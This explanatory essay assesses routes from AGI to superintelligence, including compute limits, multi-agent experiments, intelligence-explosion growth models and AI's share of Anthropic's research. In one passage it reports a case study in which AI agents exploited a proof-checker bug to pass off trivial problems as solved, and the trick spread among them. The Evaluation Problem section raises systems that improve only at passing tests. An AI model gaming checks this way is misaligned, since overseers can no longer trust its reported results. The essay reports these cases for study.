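Electricity sets a similar limit. If the energy efficiency of chips improves as quickly as their computing per dollar, electricity use grows in line with spending, which again means 9,500-fold in ten years. A one-gigawatt AI site, the scale that companies are now building, would then need 9.5 terawatts, more than twice the roughly 3.5 terawatts that the whole world generates on average today. Some companies propose to put data centres in orbit, but the DeepMind researchers point out that frequent launches could damage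 the ozone layer and that crowded orbits raise the risk of collisions.

Doubling the number of chips can yield less than double the useful work, because as models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating with it. A processor can calculate only as fast as memory delivers the numbers, and thousands of processors working on one model must constantly exchange results. To avoid this loss, engineers would have to find better ways to build memory and connections.

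All this makes a decade of tenfold growth very unlikely unless the economy changes radically. A few more years of it look plausible. Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without major blockers until about 2030, for a total of perhaps a thousandfold, and flat spending would produce the same total in five years.

Larger models also need more data, and forecasters expect developers to run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models that train naively on their own output tend to stagnate or get worse. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, avoided this problem. It used search to find better moves than its network first suggested, trained the network to prefer those moves, and repeated the process until it was superhuman. Developers can do something similar with language models by generating many attempts at a problem and training on the successful ones.

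More computing power and more copies can be enough only if there is a reliable way to recognise success. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is independent confirmation that a text is true, and that more computing doesn't supply it. A computer can check a chess game or a formal proof in moments, but checking a purchase or a medical treatment means waiting for its outcome in the world. The paper also considers chains of actions. If each of $k$ steps succeeds independently with probability $\delta$, the whole chain succeeds with probability $\delta^k$, so six steps at 90% each all succeed only 53% of the time. This assumes that the agent never retries. An agent that noticed each failure and tried once more would raise every step to 99% and the chain to 94%, but noticing a failure also requires a check.

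Their preferred remedy is to train agents on commercial supply platforms. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so the remedy deserves some suspicion, but their diagnosis holds regardless of the remedy.

### What copying adds

Even if individual systems never got much beyond human level, growing computing power would let developers run more of them, and run them faster. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the small adjustments that training makes to each network. Developers could train one specialist, run thousands of copies while demand lasted, and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

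Organisations of AGIs might also work differently from human ones. Human institutions need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AGI manager could in principle talk to every worker. AGIs could also organise themselves as markets, trading services with one another. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster with more computing power, would amount to superintelligence.

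Whether more copies of an AGI would be enough depends largely on which tasks they could do together. Human groups outperform individuals partly because members work in parallel and partly because they know different things. Copies could work in parallel immediately, but they would start with the same knowledge and blind spots. In today's AI collectives, specialisation often means giving the same model different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work alone.

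### What experiments with teams measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of AI agents beat a single agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and organised the teams in four ways:

- Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers together.
- Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work.
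- Decentralised teams debated among themselves.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct discussion between the others.

Across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, the researchers gave teams and single agents the same tools and matched their computing budgets. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Worst team against a single agent | Best team against a single agent |
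|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. The independent agents accounted for the +57%, so most of the best team's gain did not require communication. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

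Kim and colleagues also found that coordination added overhead, ranging from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams. Independent teams were the worst at containing mistakes. By one measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. The effect on final answers was far smaller. Teams' overall error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

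Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right. There is only thin evidence for a general rule that would count against collectives of highly capable AGIs. PlanCraft had both a high single-agent score and steps that had to happen in order, so either could explain its result. The models date from 2025, and two benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination. More importantly, because the budgets were matched, the experiment tested whether to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents, while the route from AGI to superintelligence assumes that developers add computing for every new agent.

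Larger teams still have to communicate. If every agent talks to every other, $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and about 50 million for ten thousand. Fred Brooks's book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, is known for the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured what AI teams achieve per token as they grow. It found a non-linear pattern, with unstructured teams working efficiently only within a certain range of sizes. Structured coordination helped by limiting the overhead.

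Fast sharing also spreads bad ideas. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let agents replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents warned the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. This suggests that a large collective needs something like referees.

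### Do present methods lack something?

Another objection is that no amount of today's AI would produce superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, largely because they learn from text and lack a good internal model of the physical world. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough even for AGI. Developers train a model and then freeze it, so it can consult notes but does not improve with practice the way a new employee does. Further training on new material can erase older skills. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and copies of an AGI would need it to pool their experience as they worked.

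The objection is strongest as an argument against reaching AGI at all. A human-level system would presumably already have continual learning, so lacking it would no longer be an obstacle to superintelligence. The DeepMind researchers think that developers may fill such gaps by adding components to today's models. Some theory supports this optimism, since training a network to predict vast amounts of varied data resembles, in the limit, how the ideal agent AIXI learns about its environment. The researchers call this case neither complete nor conclusive. If it fails, progress may depend on a new approach, such as brain-like chips or training by reinforcement from the start, and nobody can forecast when that would arrive.

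Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, proposes that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts. They can recombine ideas such as force and causality, but people first had to extract those ideas from the world. This "abstraction barrier" could persist beyond AGI. In the report's thought experiment, a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The researchers think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

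They are probably right, but no person from that time could have done it either. Humanity needed more than two centuries, new mathematics and much better instruments. A fairer test would give a large collective of models the same instruments and see whether it reached the same result faster. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has suggested a narrower test in which an AI gets only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to produce general relativity. He said in 2025 that no current system could do it.

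Lerchner's underlying argument, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is that computation can't produce consciousness, because only an experiencing agent can divide continuous physics into meaningful symbols. Even if that is true, a system without experience might still find a new concept that improves its predictions, and experiments could confirm that it works. The barrier is better understood as an open question about how far training on human data can go.

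### The mathematics of 2026

The largest public demonstration of a collective came on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It concludes that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000.

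According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and generating about 130 billion tokens. That comes to about 13 million tokens per agent and nearly 50,000 per message. There were some 50 million possible pairs of agents, so most pairs can't have exchanged individual messages. The agents seem to have worked mostly in parallel, which fits what Kim and colleagues found in financial analysis.

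In the days after OpenAI's announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the Navier-Stokes proof and that the Clay institute had not accepted it, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean makes an error inside the proof very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI's result covers statements C and D in Clay's formulation, which concern breakdown and allow a smooth external force on the fluid.

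Other results need similar care. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. They also list a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would limit the speed-ups quantum computers can offer, along with "candidate refutations" of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. This wording is rightly cautious, because experts still have to check a manuscript that has no formal proof.

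If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, it is good evidence for the kind of threshold that the reply to Ord described. No cheap query had solved the problem, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The proof is weaker evidence for the value of running many agents, because they ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A controlled comparison would have required giving a single agent the same model and budget.

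OpenAI's claimed Navier-Stokes proof is also weak evidence against the abstraction barrier, because a system can find a very hard proof within an existing theory without being able to invent the next theory. People had already stated the problem and developed much of the relevant mathematics. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a related result about fluids without friction. They also used AI models, and built on an approach pioneered by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, notes that they published Lean versions of their work. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that AI companies were producing answers without insight into why an approach works, which often matters more to mathematics than the answer.

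The DeepMind researchers reply that collectives could exceed humans even if each member stays behind the barrier. This is convincing for work that agents can divide up and check, including much of mathematics and programming, but less convincing for inventing concepts. If no copy can form a new concept, running a million copies helps only if concepts can emerge from their interaction. Human science offers no clear precedent for this, because individual scientists can already form concepts. Such a collective might still outperform a whole research field on most problems, since most research extends existing ideas. But DeepMind's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, and the collective could fall short of it on the few that need a new way of thinking.

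## Would AI that does AI research accelerate its own progress?

A developer with many copies of an AGI could use them to do AI research, and most of the developers' plans include this step. The idea that the improved AIs would then make further improvements is the modern form of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It has the same gap as the original, because progress accelerates only if the AIs get better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

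### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. In one round, AI systems would propose a change to a training method, write the code, test it on a small model and interpret the result. Changes that worked would go into the next system, which would take over the research. AI could also help design better chips, but chip factories take years to build. Most of the debate therefore concerns a loop that improves only software, with the number of chips fixed.

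One generation of AI can pass on better code to the next. Genewein and colleagues add data, such as proofs and tools that save later systems from repeating the work, and specialisation, which frees resources for more agents. They compare this with human history, in which recent progress came mostly from culture and the division of labour because genes change slowly. An AI system's code and design correspond to genes, but AI researchers could rewrite them within days.

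Weak versions of the loop already exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A 1% saving shows that AI can improve AI, but not that the improvements would compound. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided on whether the improvements would compound.

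### A model of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the mechanism with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, after which the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce grows. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and under this formula infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

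Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce also doubles at each step. Progress slows down in the version where the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, and speeds up in the version where it grows by less than that. If the number exactly doubled, the pace would stay constant.

Economists express the same thing as an equation for the growth rate of software quality:

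$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is software quality, the amount of useful cognitive work a given set of chips can do. $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It would be 1 if doubling the effort always doubled the growth rate, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves.

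If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, small differences between the exponents have these effects:

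| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Software quality after 5 years | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | About 7% shorter | 59 times | 7.5 years |
| 0 | The same | 32 times | 10 years |
| −0.1 | About 7% longer | 21 times | 13.9 years |

With +0.1, the doublings take 12 months, 11.2 months, 10.4 months and so on, and the total converges:

$$\frac{12}{1-2^{-0.1}} \approx 179 \text{ months, or about 15 years}$$

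At that point software quality would be infinite, which growth theorists call a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must become inaccurate before then.

### Why acceleration need not mean an explosion within months

In the accelerating example, progress speeds up from the first day, yet after five years software is less than twice as good as it would have been with steady growth. The doubling time falls below one month only after 36 doublings, which take almost 14 years and make software about 70 billion times as good as at the start. Fixed hardware might well reach its limits before then. Knowing that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ therefore doesn't help much in predicting the next few years unless the difference is large.

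The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, every later doubling would also take a twelfth as long, and the 15 years would become 15 months. Eth and Davidson expect a jump of roughly this kind when AI takes over the research, because the chips used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might reduce this to a month or two. But they note that the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

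A loop that is slowing down can still be fast at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's scenarios, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. Software improves about thirtyfold in the first 300 days. They compare this, very roughly, with the yearly gain in the best AI systems in 2025 from hardware, spending and software together. The sign of $\lambda-\beta$ determines the long-run behavior, but a government or a safety team may care more about the first year.

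Even people who take the loop seriously expect it to end. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess that it has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

All these figures assume that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let AI do more work per chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The symbol $A$ combines the two. If some essential tasks still need people, making the AI more efficient doesn't speed up those tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise makes AI's effect on a research field depend on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much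 the remaining tasks hold up the rest. In the simplest case, where the tasks follow one another, AI that did 90% of a project instantly would make the whole project only ten times as fast.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. Eth and Davidson call it $r$: the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Past research by humans can supply an estimate because the returns to effort should be similar whoever makes it. Most of the figures they collected come from Epoch AI:

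| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, on rough assumptions |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, and its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, ignoring changes in their ability. Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 because they think these studies mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made to models after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing quickly.

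Those adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes very different outcomes. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, an $r$ of 2 gives a singularity after about three and a half years. With an $r$ of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes, and the evidence supports little more than that.

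The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Over those years, chip density doubled about 21 times while the research workforce doubled about four times, which gives an $r$ of around 5. If chips had been doing the research, returns that high would have been more than enough to make progress accelerate, even though people often cite the 18-fold increase as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson give similar figures for hardware, about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though they suspect that both are too high.

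The chip figures show that research gets harder, which everyone in this debate accepts. They don't show that it gets harder too quickly for AI to accelerate its own progress, or that software will do as well as chips did.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model beyond software. In the extended model, progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Better chips and larger budgets might therefore sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise die out. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

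That result depends on software research being fully automated at the outset, which is the hard part. Basil Halperin, an economist who co-wrote the paper, said in 2026 that AGI had plainly not arrived. He can consistently think that current systems are a long way from automating software research and that economic growth would be explosive once some system could.

### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

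AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, because researchers usually test a training method by training a model with it. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers would have to share the same capacity for experiments. The feedback loop might then stall, because adding researchers would not allow more experiments to be run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, firms increase the amount of computing they use per researcher by $\sigma$%. A high elasticity means that firms can easily swap one for the other. Whitfill and Wu replace research effort $R$ with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

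$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$K$ is computing power for research, $L$ is cognitive labour (human or AI), and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. With equal weights and a fixed amount of computing, adding researchers increases effective research effort as follows:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
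|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the effort. Whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, a software-only loop explodes only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion again requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$.

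If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to labour's share of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes that assumption about research in general, and takes a share of about 70% from data on American research spending. Progress would then accelerate if $0.7\lambda$ exceeded $\beta$, which is a somewhat harder condition to meet.

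To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations of staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers a good substitute for computing power. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest current models could be run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

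The two estimates differ because they use different prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and firms spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if computing could replace staff. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Since firms kept shifting spending toward computing even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

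The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every firm in every year. That assumption effectively fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which their second version needs to measure, so they warn that that version's estimate could be badly wrong.

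The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. The reply in Whitfill and Wu's second version is that better algorithms also make frontier models more powerful by the same factor, so a researcher who needs results at the frontier can run no more experiments than before.

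Small experiments could reduce the computing power that AI research needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But a one-time thousandfold reduction doesn't change whether growth accelerates unless AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large systems from small ones. They might, and they might also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, or concentrate on prompting and tools, which need little computing. Eth and Davidson list all of these possibilities, but nobody has measured how much they would help.

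Besides computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as possible bottlenecks the computing power for running the AI researchers and for the final training run, as well as good data. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but their finding doesn't establish how fast it will advance.

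Extra researchers could also be less useful because they have to work at the same time. Standard models treat $\lambda$ as constant, so the same percentage increase in researchers has the same proportional effect whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, since extra effort helps only if people can split research into different useful tasks and recombine the results. A million researchers can't make a chain of experiments go a million times as fast if each experiment depends on the last. The article still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

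### How long could acceleration last?

An intelligence explosion would carry AI far beyond people only if growth kept accelerating over a long range. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the claim of such sustained growth needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. He expects good ideas to become scarcer and physical resources to run short, and thinks that one slow, essential step could hold up the whole process. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

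The point about linear gains exposes a weakness in the growth model, which measures how much research AI can do rather than how intelligent it is. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as one "doubling" if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. A hundredfold increase in $A$ might therefore mean a far better scientist or a hundred times as many equally good ones.

Thorstad's argument works well against predictions of endless acceleration but less well against predictions of a shorter burst, because a thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit of AI capability on fixed hardware lies just above human level. People are probably simply the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI systems to match them will probably need far more computation to train than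 a brain uses while growing up, which would leave room for more efficient training. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, accelerating and then levelling off well before any singularity, but they don't know where the levelling off would begin.

AI researchers, like human ones, have to wait for physical experiments and for the next model to train. If each generation took several months to train, progress would come in steps several months apart, however fast the researchers thought.

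Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency improvement to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to three weeks and still make the model ten times larger. This works only if efficiency keeps improving quickly, since gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it. Experiments on living organisms are harder to shorten, so software could progress much faster than medicine.

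### How would anyone know that the next system was better?

In each round of self-improvement, someone or something has to decide which changes to keep. This is easy for a chess program because the better version wins more games. General intelligence has no such score, especially not one that also detects unsafe behaviour. This is the Evaluation Problem, which Genewein and colleagues consider one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Without good feedback, a system could get better only at passing its tests, and then build successors with the same fault. Agents at the simulated mathematics conference did something similar when they exploited the bug in the proof checker.

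AI could help write tests and assist human judges. Verified programming, in which a computer checks a proof that new code behaves as specified, could make some changes safer. People could also break a hard judgement into pieces small enough for weaker systems to handle. The DeepMind researchers still regard generality and safety as open problems.

The Evaluation Problem is much less serious for gains in efficiency. Developers can already measure whether a new method reaches the same prediction error with half the computation, without a general test of intelligence. AI that does AI research could therefore make AI much more efficient long before anyone has a reliable way to tell whether it is becoming more intelligent.

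*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that coding is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. For most jobs, the written record only describes the work, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

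Reed also doesn't think that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice, because they couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was any good, and some information doesn't exist until real people choose what to buy or whom to trust. Even in coding, he notes, automatic grading is imperfect, since human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

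One obvious reply is that a superintelligence could learn on the job. It would need only a very good learning method, which AI researchers could perfect in the data centre. Reed answers that they couldn't compare learning methods without a wide range of real problems, which evolution had. But people can learn calculus and company law, which played no part in human evolution. A learning method developed on one set of problems can therefore work on very different ones, although how far this extends to AI is unknown. Developers' systems also aren't isolated from real problems, since millions of people already use them for work and some of that experience can go into training.

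Reed is more convincing about speed than about the final outcome. He argues that AI would need practice in the world, one field at a time, before it could become superintelligent, but he doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, an accelerating loop would first produce superhuman AI researchers and programmers, and general superintelligence as DeepMind defines it would come later. Reed welcomes the delay, but it makes Altman's order harder to follow. Developers would have to put very capable systems to work throughout the economy before they could build a superintelligence, so much of the wide access that Altman places second would have to come first.

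## How much AI research do AI systems do today?

The growth models behind the idea of an intelligence explosion mostly assume that AI does all of the research. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached that point, but in 2026 both began to publish figures on how much of their research their own models do. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because staff used AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

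### Code written by Claude

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts lines in production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because some of the remaining lines were generated by other software rather than typed by a person. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90% or more, a figure that also includes scripts and experimental code.

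The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One reason is that staff now take on jobs they would once have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

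### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, that half shrinks from 50 hours to five and the project takes 55 hours. The whole is then about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

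$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even instant coding would only double the speed of this project, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human review became a bottleneck once Claude produced more code.

The example assumes that each project still needs the same amount of code. If that were true at Anthropic, code output could at most have doubled as well. An eightfold rise means that people have changed how they work and now write far more code for each project. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much extra research this represents. He assumed that staff used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that people divide their time sensibly. The table shows his results for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work.

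| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, people will spend less time coding, so only a very large coding speed-up could explain the eightfold output, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for thinking. If code easily replaces other work, people will spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the output.

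A company's progress also depends on its computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: the overall speed-up is roughly the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55. Eight times as much code corresponds to 2.8 times as much research per person, which by this rule makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

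These estimates depend on the new lines of code being about as useful as the old ones. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, Kwa's figure for each researcher falls to about 2, which would mean an overall speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5. Staff may also write code that barely matters, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate for each researcher, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

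Researchers' own estimates are larger but less trustworthy. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. By October, staff using the newest internal model put the gain at about 12 times in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the whole company's.

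### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 requires much more. An AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

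Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, from broad to specific. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using a separate model is better than letting one model grade its own work, but both could easily misjudge what counts as leading in the same way.

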